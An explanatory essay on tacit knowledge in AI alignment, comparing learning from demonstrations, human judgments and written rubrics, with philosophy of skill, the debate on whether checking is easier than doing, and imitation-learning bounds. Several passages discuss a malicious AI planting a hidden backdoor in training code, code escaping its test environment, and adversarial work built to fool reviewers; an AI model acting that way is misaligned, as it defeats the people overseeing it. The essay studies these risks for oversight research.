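# When People Can Demonstrate Good Behavior They Cannot Reliably Evaluate or Explain

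## Doing, judging and explaining as separate abilities

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in acting or judging but does not, or cannot, put into words. The usual example is riding a bicycle, and another is recognizing a face. The idea comes from philosophy, but tacit knowledge is now a practical problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people want. People practice much of what they want from these systems, such as tact or a sense of when to leave a subject alone, better than they describe it.

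Developers teach these systems mainly by showing them examples of people behaving well, collecting people's judgments of what the systems did, and writing down instructions or criteria. Each method relies on a different human ability, and a person who has one may lack the others. The choice of method therefore determines what the systems can learn from that person.

A demonstration is an example of a person doing the task, which shows a learner what to do. Evaluation means judging behavior that someone else produced, with a score, comparison or verdict. Articulation means stating the rules, criteria or reasons behind a performance or judgment.

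A hospice patient who cannot sleep asks the night nurse whether he is going to die tonight. She sits down by his bed and waits a few seconds before asking what made him think of it. He talks about his father, who died in pain, and she learns that he fears pain more than death. She tells him what she can do about pain, and after a while he sleeps. A recording of the conversation would be a good demonstration of how to respond to such a question. Yet if a colleague asks her the next morning why she waited before speaking, she may only be able to say that it felt right.

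Some nurses learn this work by watching. In *The Effects of the Ward Environment and Language in Palliative Care*, Miller, Porter and Barbagallo (2023) interviewed six nurses in Victoria, Australia. One had followed her mentors "around for many years just picking up phrases". Another, a senior nurse, said that colleagues on general wards who had never seen good palliative care did not know what it looked like, and thought the job was to give the medication and leave. Six interviews are too few to show how common either experience is, but the senior nurse's remark suggests that judging care, like giving it, can depend on having seen it done well.

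People can judge how well something is done without being able to do it themselves. The patient's daughter, after weeks at the bedside, may know at once which nurses are good at talking with patients, yet have no idea what to say to her father. People can also explain what to do without being able to do it. For example, a trainee can recite the ward's guidance on difficult conversations and freeze when a patient starts one.

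It is less obvious how someone could do a task well but judge it badly. Part of the answer is that what one speaker says depends on what the other has just said and done, as Parry, Whittaker and colleagues (2022) stress in *RealTalk evidence-based communication training resources*. The nurse can therefore tell from the patient's next words whether her last ones were right, and adjust. When she judges a trainee's typed reply, she doesn't have that check. She has to imagine the patient and the tone of voice, and she may mark down a good reply because she would have put it differently.

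All three abilities come in degrees. A nurse might reliably spot a terrible reply but be unable to choose between two decent ones. Treating each ability as either present or absent gives eight combinations. The row in bold is the combination in the title.

| Can do it | Can judge it | Can explain it | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A driving instructor drives well, spots a learner's mistake and says what caused it |
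| Yes | Yes | No | A native speaker says "a big red bus", winces at "a red big bus" and cannot state the rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | A programmer writes sound code and can describe her method, but misses the faults in code that a colleague wrote another way |
| **Yes** | **No** | **No** | **A father settles his crying baby, cannot say what does it, and cannot tell which of two babysitters is going about it the right way** |
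| No | Yes | Yes | A retired coach can no longer play, but sees what a player is doing wrong and says so |
| No | Yes | No | A listener hears that a choir is off, but can neither sing nor say what is wrong |
| No | No | Yes | A student recites the textbook rules of negotiation, gives way at the first push, and cannot tell who is winning when others bargain |
| No | No | No | A tourist watches cricket for the first time |

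### How each ability trains a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to behave in particular ways.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the nurse's own answers. She writes replies to a few hundred messages from frightened patients, and training adjusts the model so that it gives her words a higher probability when it receives the same messages. For a message x and a reply consisting of the words y₁, y₂ and so on, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

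−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to her next word, given the message and the words she has already written. The method is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to act as a demonstrator did. The simplest form, copying the demonstrator action for action, is called behavioral cloning.

Nobody scores or explains anything here. The nurse only has to do the task, but in a form the model can take in, which in this case means text. Text leaves out the chair by the bed and the few seconds of silence, and typing an answer at a desk is a different task from giving one at a bedside. Someone must also have decided that her replies were worth copying. That decision is an evaluation too, though it can rest on her reputation or on years of calmer patients, without anyone assessing individual replies. How well a copy works in situations the examples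 didn't cover is a separate question with its own mathematical results.

Preference feedback starts from the model's replies. The model writes two answers to the same patient, the nurse picks the better one, and developers use thousands of such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply a human judge would choose. A standard version gives each reply a score r and assumes that

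P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that a reply scoring one point above its rival should win about 73% of the time, and a reply two points ahead about 88%. The language model then produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The nurse writes nothing and explains nothing, but her choices have to track what would actually help the patient. If she tends to pick whichever reply sounds warmer, the reward model will predict exactly that, and the language model will learn to sound warm. Part of the method's appeal is the belief that judging is easier than doing, which has a theoretical case behind it and some trouble in practice.

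Written criteria depend mainly on a person's ability to put into words what makes behavior good. A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score an output. The nurse might write that a good reply asks what the patient fears before offering information, and that it promises nothing the staff cannot deliver. Another model scores each reply against the list, and that score is used as the reward in training. Developers also write broader principles, have the model criticize and rewrite its own replies according to them, and train it on the results.

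This works only if the nurse's words lead a reader without her experience to the right score. That is demanding, but perhaps less so than it sounds, because a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human conversation, including many people being gentle with each other. A rubric that mentions gentleness may only need to refer to something the model has partly learned.

For some tasks, developers can rely less on human judgment because they have a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an output is correct. Unit tests do this for code and proof checkers do it for formal mathematics, but no such procedure exists for the nurse's reply.

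### Philosophers on skill and words

Long before language models existed, Ryle (1945) argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that something is the case. He was attacking the view that acting intelligently means consulting some truth and then acting on it. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and can recite them, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A maxim about applying maxims would not help, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end. Ryle also concluded that a man might know how to behave "without knowing how to give good advice", and that another might advise well and behave badly. Advising takes its own skills in abstracting, expressing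 and impressing the listener.

Ryle still thought that skill could be described. Near the end of the address he wrote that experts "cannot tell us what they know", but earlier he had allowed that one can always explain "in principle, if not in practice" why a skilled person tends to succeed. The two remarks are consistent if telling means passing on the skill, since a correct description of good chess may not turn anyone into a good player. He also held that a person with real training, unlike a circus seal that has only learned tricks, "becomes a judge of his own performance". If so, the nurse must have some judgment, because she has to notice when her own answer has gone wrong. Only experiments can settle how far that ability extends to other people's answers.

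In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On the simplest version of this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, to know how to swim is to know, of a particular way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The reply to Ryle is that his endless chain never starts, because people use what they know without deliberately consulting it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob. But suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows the fact but may still be unable to swim. Defenders answer that he does not know it in the right way, under what they call a practical mode of presentation. Critics find this notion obscure, or suspect that it is just knowing how under another name. The dispute matters less for teaching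 than one might expect, because even if the nurse's skill is knowledge of a fact, she cannot pass it on just by stating that fact.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, offered an account of why skilled people cannot put what they do into words. A skilled person relies on many small particulars to attend to the whole they make up, and knows the particulars mainly through what they contribute to it. A cyclist coordinates a complex pattern of muscle movements while attending to the ride. The cyclist cannot say what those movements are, and attending to them one by one spoils the performance.

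Polanyi applied the same account to judging. People recognize a familiar face without being able to list the features they go by, and an experienced doctor recognizes a disease in ways that no textbook taught. In training, then, verdicts can convey tacit knowledge just as demonstrations can. A nurse who picks the better of two replies without knowing why may be passing on something she could never have put in a rubric. But the verdict depends on what the judge gets to see. Polanyi mentions Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice called Gold and recognized him only from a film of Gold walking about. A nurse reading a typed transcript may likewise be missing the cues she needs to judge well.

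In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) made a stronger claim, about good conduct in particular. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires. A kind person need not have the concept of kindness, so long as she sees the kind act as "the thing to do". Sensitivity to feelings is not enough, because the right act sometimes upsets one person in order to respect another's right. McDowell holds that no set of rules captures all this. However subtle the person who writes the rules, she will meet cases in which applying them mechanically seems wrong to her. Suppose the nurse's rule is always to ask what a patient already understands before telling him anything. A man fighting for breath who asks whether this is the end may hear her question as a dodge.

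McDowell argues that her judgments can be consistent without a rule behind them. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone adding 2 each time reaches 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008. Nothing in the earlier answers ruled this out. Even when there is an explicit rule, people carry on in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as the same. If arithmetic depends on that shared sense, ethics can depend on it too without being arbitrary. Teaching also relies on it. The pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and then copes with new ones. Any general statement the teacher makes includes an implied "and so on" that only a listener who has caught on can follow.

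McDowell treats the failure of codes as obvious to an unprejudiced reader more than he proves it. Some philosophers think that principles could list the considerations for and against an act and leave the weighing to judgment. McDowell is also arguing against a very ambitious kind of code, one that settles every case by deduction. A rubric can fall far short of that and still separate most good replies from most bad ones. If McDowell is right, the rubric will have exceptions, and the nurse who wrote it will recognize many of them on sight.

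### Three meanings of "cannot explain"

A nurse may be unable to explain what she did because nobody has ever asked her properly. She may know that her patients' fears get worse after visitors leave, but have had no occasion to mention it. The blog Nintil calls this private explicit knowledge, and gives the example of laboratory suppliers' unpublished prices. Once somebody makes such knowledge public, others can learn it without effort.

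A person who does something well may also be unable to explain it without help. Parry and colleagues filmed 37 consultations between five experienced doctors and terminally ill patients in a British hospice, then analyzed the recordings and detailed transcripts. They say this kind of analysis uncovers practices that are "normally tacit", meaning that speakers use them without being conscious of it. Analysts could still put many of these practices into words. For example, the doctors used posture, gaze and silence to hand the conversation to the patient, and they asked for the patient's own view before giving a prognosis. Asking the doctors would probably have revealed less, since self-report gives only "indirect and partial evidence" of how clinicians talk, according to the review *Communicating with patients and families about illness progression and end of life*. Parry and colleagues cite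 training based on such descriptions that measurably changed how practitioners talk, though mostly in narrow matters such as the wording of one question. In their own course, they paired the descriptions with video clips and avoided scripts.

The remaining possibility is that she cannot explain at all. Polanyi reports an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise by twitching a muscle too slightly to feel, so they could not have described what they were doing in any interview. The experimenters could describe it, because they detected the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times. McDowell's claim is stronger. If he is right, no observer with any instrument could write down the complete rule for kind conduct, because there is no such rule.

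Writers often fail to distinguish these cases. The *Tacit Knowledge* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, defines the term as knowledge that "can't properly be transmitted via verbal or written instruction". This definition fits the last case and implies that someone has tried to transmit the knowledge. A nurse who says "I just knew" could be in any of the three cases, and she may not know which. To find out, a developer would have to ask her, then go through a recording with her, and then give her words to someone who has never sat with a dying patient and see how well that person does.

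## Is judging easier than doing? The theoretical argument

If the nurse could reliably pick out good replies, it would matter much less that she cannot explain her own. A model could write thousands of replies, and developers could train it on her choices. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) bases a research plan on a similar hope. Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do most alignment research while people checked the results with AI assistance. The plan needs checking research to be easier than doing it, and Leike argued that "evaluation is easier than generation" across a very wide range of tasks.

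### Leike's examples

His most formal example is the class of problems called NP. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP problem quickly, but finding one may take a very long time. Suppose a ward manager has to put each of 30 nurses on either days or nights. Each of her rules lists three assignments, such as Ana on nights, Ben on days and Carla on nights, and the rota must include at least one of them. She can check a finished rota by reading down the list of rules. To find a rota that satisfies them all by trying every possibility, she might have to go through 2³⁰ rotas, more than a billion. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves every NP problem quickly, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

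In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst cases of such problems take exponential time (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). The gap between finding and checking solutions is therefore smaller in theory than many had assumed, but little has changed in practice. Szeider (2026, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*) calculated that the new algorithm just searches exhaustively on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could hold an input of that size or larger.

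Leike's other examples are more familiar. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Employers spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. If their assessments were worthless, promotions and dismissals would be close to random.

In most of these cases, though, the judge has outside evidence. Spectators have a scoreboard, and shoppers can use the phone for a week. Leike himself mentions nutritional supplements, where buyers would need a laboratory to know what they are getting and the market is often full of poor products. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds cases where checking is no easier than doing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a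 few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier, since an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark.

### How well do reviewers judge research?

Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours. Four reviewers together spend about 12 hours judging it. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept or reject them, which Leike calls "an incredibly high agreement rate".

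The figure comes from an experiment that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. As program chairs in 2021, they sent a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 203 of 882 papers. But each committee accepted only about 22.7% of the papers, and two committees that reject most papers will often agree by luck. If both had chosen at random at that rate, they would have agreed on

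1 − 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 65%

of papers. Reading the papers therefore raised agreement from 65% to 77%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. Leike also cites 94% agreement on which papers deserved a talk or a special mention, but chance alone would give about the same number, because so few papers qualify. One committee picked 29 and the other 25, and they had three in common.

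Some of the disagreement was mild. Committees could mark decisions that might go the other way, and if such near misses count as agreement, disagreement falls from 23% to 16%. Later estimates for ICLR, another large machine learning conference, look similar. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores from 2017 to 2025, recorded after reviewers had discussed the papers, to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) found that scores from before the discussion had become less informative each year since 2023. In their simulation of the latest round, new reviewers would accept only 47% of the papers accepted the first time, compared with 32% by chance.

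Agreement is also a poor measure of good judgment. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that two committees could agree perfectly by scoring each paper on its number of references. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who moved their scores toward one another without learning anything new about the papers. The reviewers agreed more, but the list of accepted papers got worse.

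Cortes and Lawrence, who ran an earlier version of the two-committee experiment in 2014, counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no relation to citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers could identify poor papers well but not good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but if the pattern is general, training on human choices would steer a model away from bad work and then give it less and less guidance as its work improved.

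Leike's comparison of hours shows that judging a paper takes much less time than writing one, but not that the judgment is reliable. Reviewers have also usually written such papers themselves, so the comparison can't show how much one person's ability to judge papers can differ from their ability to write them.

### The exceptions Leike grants

Leike does not think judging is always easier than doing. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours. A computer can easily turn a picture of a dog into a hash, a string of scrambled data, but nobody can tell from the string that the picture showed a dog.

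Work that someone has designed to mislead is also harder to judge. For instance, an attacker can plant a hidden flaw in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers in its training. If a malicious AI system wrote training code that did this, a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. Programmers normally check code partly by running it, but that is unsafe if the code might break out of its test environment. Leike suggests that in that case, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

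He also discusses an AI system that has something like tacit knowledge. Suppose it writes a program that works only if a certain large number is prime. It has a reliable "intuition" that the number is prime, but no evidence. Leike would have the reviewers throw the program out, because they cannot distinguish a correct intuition from a deception. He accepts that this could be a serious loss. The loss would be especially large for the knowledge this report is about, since a judge who insists on reasons would also throw out good replies from the nurse.

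### A program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle. He points out that NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the examples from NP support only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy: a program can just print "hello" and stop. But no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

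To see why, suppose someone had such a checker. She could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program as input and runs the checker to test whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if it is no, Contrary halts. Now she gives Contrary its own text. It will loop forever if the checker's answer is that it halts, and halt if the answer is that it loops. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

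Some commenters objected that the comparison is unfair. In the usual examples from NP, "generating" means solving a problem that someone else has set, whereas Wentworth's programmer picks her own program. That is a fair complaint about the slogan, but the nurse is in the same position as the programmer. She can write a reply that she can vouch for, but she must judge replies that someone else picked.

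### Sending the work back

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, thought the example had little bearing on whether people can hand work over to AI. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings you one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. You would need very precise instruments to check it, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, if you ask for a program that halts and receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, you can ask for a different program.

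Wentworth replied that this works for borderline cases but not against an adversary, who will look for work that seems fine to you but isn't, so you won't know to send it back. He added that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a problem.

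His main reply was that judges can have help. Finding a security hole in a large program is very hard because the defender has to check every place an attacker might get in. But once someone points to the hole, it is usually easy to confirm. Leike relies on the same idea in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, which describes a second AI system pointing out possible bugs and a person deciding whether they are real. Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce a flaw that was still hard to confirm after someone had pointed it out.

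Wentworth answered that if such flaws were common, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence. Christiano disagreed, arguing that one can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see whether flaws become more common as they get harder to confirm. He added that in software, one can also settle an argument by attacking the system. He had looked at some entries to a contest for programs with hidden malicious behavior, and found that even laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

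Christiano has the stronger argument in the case of software, where a successful attack proves that a flaw was real. The nurse often has no such proof. If a critic warns her that a reply will make the patient feel dismissed, she may not be able to tell whether the critic is right, and there may be no patient to ask. Another commenter raised a difficulty that applies to software too. Confirming each flaw as it comes up does not tell you when there are none left, and you need to know that before relying on the work.

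In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI is about whether checking is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate a great deal. In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of a desk and screen that hold your neck at a bad angle. You adjust without noticing, your neck hurts hours later, and it takes some work to figure out why. Others replied that it is easy to check the main thing about a chair, which is that you can sit on it. Wentworth agreed, but said the properties people can easily check rarely include all the ones they care about.

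### When the judge can solve the problem herself

One commenter on Wentworth's original post defended the principle by arguing that, for any fixed yes-or-no problem, checking never has to be harder than solving. If the judge can decide what counts as a proof, and there is a method for finding proofs, she can ignore whatever the other person gives her, run the method herself and accept if it finds a proof. As the commenter says, this is the trivial part of the theory, and the substantial part is the belief that checking is much easier than solving for some problems.

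The nurse can do something similar by writing her own reply before she reads the model's. For a yes-or-no question, she would then only have to check whether the two answers match. But two good replies to a frightened man may use very different words, so if the model's reply differs from hers, she still has to judge whether it is good.

Judging work may also be easy if the person who did it can explain it. Another commenter gives the example of a number that is the product of two primes. Making one only takes a multiplication, such as 43 × 47 = 2021. To check that a very large number is the product of two primes, a judge would have to factor it, which is hard, but the person who made it can supply the primes. A programmer can similarly explain why her loop must end. A nurse with tacit knowledge can't give such an explanation, so a colleague has to review her work without one.

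### Staying on familiar ground

Wentworth's programmer succeeds because she can write only programs she knows will halt, such as those without loops or other repetition. The judge cannot choose which programs to evaluate. More generally, let G be the set of all good outputs and K the part of G that a person knows to be good. She needs only one output from K to do the task well, but to judge well she must also give the right verdict on outputs outside K, some of them good and some bad.

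Engineers often avoid this problem by restricting the input they accept. One of the commenters notes that most websites do not let users enter raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because verifying that it is harmless is difficult. These sites instead offer a simpler format in which users can do little damage.

An expert may be in the programmer's position without realizing it. Over the years the nurse has learned to answer "Am I going to die tonight?" by asking what the patient is afraid of. She can be good at her job without knowing which other replies would work. A model might instead tell the patient that he is unlikely to die tonight, explain why, and ask whom he would like to have with him. Some patients may want that answer, but she has never given it, so she hasn't seen how patients respond to it, and her success with her own approach is little evidence about this one.

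She could follow Christiano's advice and reject anything she isn't sure of. Suppose a model writes 100 replies, of which 60 are good, and 15 of the good ones resemble her own. If she accepts only those 15, she approves no bad replies but rejects 45 good ones. A model trained on her choices would learn to write roughly as she does, which it could have learned from her examples. If she tries to judge the unfamiliar replies instead, she will approve some bad ones, and training will make those more likely along with the good ones. This can happen even if no one is trying to fool her, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

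An expert's good record is therefore weak evidence that she can judge work unlike her own, but this doesn't mean that judging is usually harder than doing. People can often judge work they have never done, as the patient's daughter did, and the nurse may have a sense of how patients react that also applies to replies she would never give. Experiments are needed to measure how well performers judge other people's work.

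### What a mistaken judge's scores reveal

Even a judge with sound values gives misleading scores if she is wrong about what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers approved because it seemed to be grasping it. If developers had known what the viewers believed, they could have interpreted the approval as approval of grasping. Lang and Forré work out when this kind of correction is possible.

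In their model, any behavior b has certain features, such as being simple or containing an error. Let fᵢ(b) be how much of feature i the behavior really has, gᵢ(b) how much the judge believes it has, and wᵢ how much she values that feature. Then the true value of the behavior, by her own standards, and the score she gives it are

V(b) = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(b)  and  S(b) = Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(b).

The developer knows her scores, the real features and what she believes about them, but not her weights wᵢ. Suppose he changes the weights by amounts dᵢ. If Σᵢ dᵢ gᵢ(b) = 0 for every behavior she has judged, the new weights predict the same scores. If Σᵢ dᵢ fᵢ(b) is also nonzero for some possible behavior, the two sets of weights give that behavior different values, and he cannot tell from her scores which is right. Lang and Forré prove that if no such change exists, her scores determine the true value of every behavior,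 including those she misjudged.

In one of their examples, a programmer scores four pieces of code. Suppose her weights are −10 for a security vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity. The table lists the features she believes each piece has and the resulting score.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
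| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Code D contains a vulnerability that she has missed, so its true value to her is 3 − 10 = −7. The developer can work out most of her weights. He gets 3 for validity from D, and can then get −2 for a syntax error from A and 1 for simplicity from B. But the vulnerability column is all zeros, so any weight for vulnerabilities fits her scores. He could choose +10 and train a model to write insecure code without contradicting any of them. If he wrongly assumed that she had noticed everything, he would take her score of 3 for D as evidence that vulnerabilities do not matter to her.

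One more piece of code can fix this. Suppose she sees code E, which is valid but has a vulnerability that she notices, and gives it −7. The developer can infer that a vulnerability has a weight of −10. Since he also knows that she missed the vulnerability in D, he can correct D's value from 3 to −7. Lang and Forré use this kind of case to show that a developer can sometimes learn a person's values correctly despite her mistakes.

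However, he has to know what she believed about each piece of code, including what she overlooked. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify this exactly for a real person. They suggest using AI models to approximate it, but leave testing this to future work. Specifying the nurse's beliefs would be even harder, because she could not list the features she responds to.

The programmer's own code might contain information that her scores leave out. If she always uses a database library that blocks a certain kind of attack, her programs will be safe from that attack even if she would never spot the weakness in someone else's code. A model that copied her closely would probably use the library too, even if nobody had judged whether using it was a good idea.

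## What examples can and cannot teach: formal results

The programmer's library shows that an example can include details nobody judged or even noticed. The nurse's replies contain many such details, including which topic she raises first and what she leaves unsaid. Her verdict on someone else's reply shows only whether she liked it more or less than another. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out what a learner can learn from examples alone and when it needs something else.

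### How much information is in an example

One way to compare verdicts with demonstrations is to treat both as choices. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) explain in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that a person comparing two behaviors chooses one of two, while a demonstrator chooses one out of all possible behaviors. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, and less if the developer could have guessed the choice.

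A written reply carries far more information. Suppose the nurse in effect chooses each word from eight equally likely options. Each word then carries three bits, because 2³ = 8, and a 300-word reply carries 900 bits. She would have to make at least 900 comparisons to convey as much.

But most of those 900 bits have nothing to do with what makes a reply good. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, note that a mathematics question can have millions of correct solutions, which differ in approach, wording and even punctuation. There are also many good ways to answer a frightened patient. Suppose one in 1,000 possible replies is good, and the nurse picks one of the good ones at random. It takes about 10 bits to narrow all possible replies down to the good ones, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. The other 890 bits only record which good reply she happened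 to write. Her reply therefore contains at most about 10 bits about what counts as good, which is still ten times the maximum for a comparison.

Examples also don't show which of their features matter. If the nurse calls every patient "love", a model trained on her replies will learn that as readily as her habit of asking what they fear. And her examples show only what she would do. If the model has a bad habit that she has never had, such as quoting survival statistics, it can't learn from her replies how bad that habit is, whereas she can address it directly with a verdict. Brown and colleagues trained simulated agents on several kinds of computer-generated feedback and found that combining them was often better than relying on one.

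### Errors that build up

A model trained to imitate someone affects what happens next through its own actions. If it says something cold, the patient may become angry, and the nurse's examples may contain no angry patients because she never made anyone angry. The model is then in a situation its training didn't cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly these mistakes can compound.

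Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let ε be the chance that the copy acts differently from the expert at a given step, measured in the situations the expert gets into. If J is the expected number of mistakes, their bound is

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The copy could first go wrong at any of T steps, with probability ε at each, and that first error could spoil up to T steps, which gives a bound of T²ε extra mistakes. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound allows 100² × 0.01 = 100 extra mistakes, or one at every step. If errors had no effect on later steps, there would be 100 × 0.01 = 1.

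The bound is an upper limit, and even a task in which the first mistake ruins every later step stays below it. In such a task, the chance that the copy has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up gives about 37 mistakes over 100 steps and about 0.5 over 10 steps, so making the task ten times longer leads to about 70 times as many mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a repair called DAgger. The developer first trains a model on the expert's examples, then lets the model act and records the situations it gets into. The expert writes down what she would do in each of them. The developer adds her answers to the examples, trains the model again and repeats the process. The new bound is

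J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε,

where ε is now the error rate in the copy's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. If a mistake costs only the step on which it happens, u is 1, and an error rate of 1% over 100 steps leads to at most one extra mistake. If mistakes are impossible to undo, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. The method beat earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game, where a human was the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

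DAgger suits someone who can do a task but not evaluate it. The nurse reads a conversation in which the model has upset a patient and writes what she would say next, without having to score the model's reply or say what was wrong with it. However, she has to respond to situations that she would not have caused. She may be good at keeping patients calm but not know what to say to one whom the model has just insulted. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) lists as a related open problem how an expert can supply good actions from bad situations. It also proves that when actions vary continuously, as with the force in a robot's joints, a copy's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system being controlled is stable.

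For many other tasks, plain copying may be safer than the 2010 bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied copying with the logarithmic loss, which is the quantity developers minimize in supervised fine-tuning. Instead of counting errors step by step, they asked how likely the copy is to depart from the expert anywhere in a whole conversation. If it never departs, it loses nothing, and if it does, it loses at most R, the largest total reward available. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

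V(expert) − V(copy) ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n.

Here V is the expected total reward, n is the number of demonstrations, and N is the number of ways of behaving that the learner considers. The number of steps does not appear in the bound. If each step can earn one point, R equals T, so doubling the task's length doubles the possible loss instead of quadrupling it. The older bound is still correct. It takes the error rate per step as given, whereas the newer one includes how far training reduces errors.

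The improvement depends on the learner being capable of behaving exactly as the expert does and using the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, no method of consulting the expert during training is better in general than learning from examples alone. If the expert's behavior varies, as the nurse's does, the number of examples needed can again grow with the square of the length, even if the learner consults her during training.

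In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the copy noticeably worse. The copy did get worse with length when the task was closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex expert. Foster and colleagues also constructed cases where consulting the expert helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first move is too complicated to learn from a reasonable number of examples, but a simple second move can correct any mistake. Similarly, a model might never master the nurse's opening words but still learn from her how to recover from a poor start.

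The learner may also be unable to behave as the expert does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that such a learner could still avoid the build-up of errors in principle, but that there is a limit to how far any efficient algorithm can do so.

### What the expert sees and the learner does not

The nurse looks at her patient and writes, "I can see you're in pain." A model that has only the text learns to write the same sentence without seeing anyone, because her examples leave out what she saw.

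*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with a simple game. In each round, one of five levers is correct. The expert knows which one, but the learner doesn't. After each pull, both see a sometimes inaccurate signal of whether the lever was correct. A learner could find the correct lever by trying all five and watching the signals. But in recordings of the expert, the lever pulled so far is usually the correct one. A learner trained only on these recordings makes a random first guess, then treats that guess as if the expert had made it.

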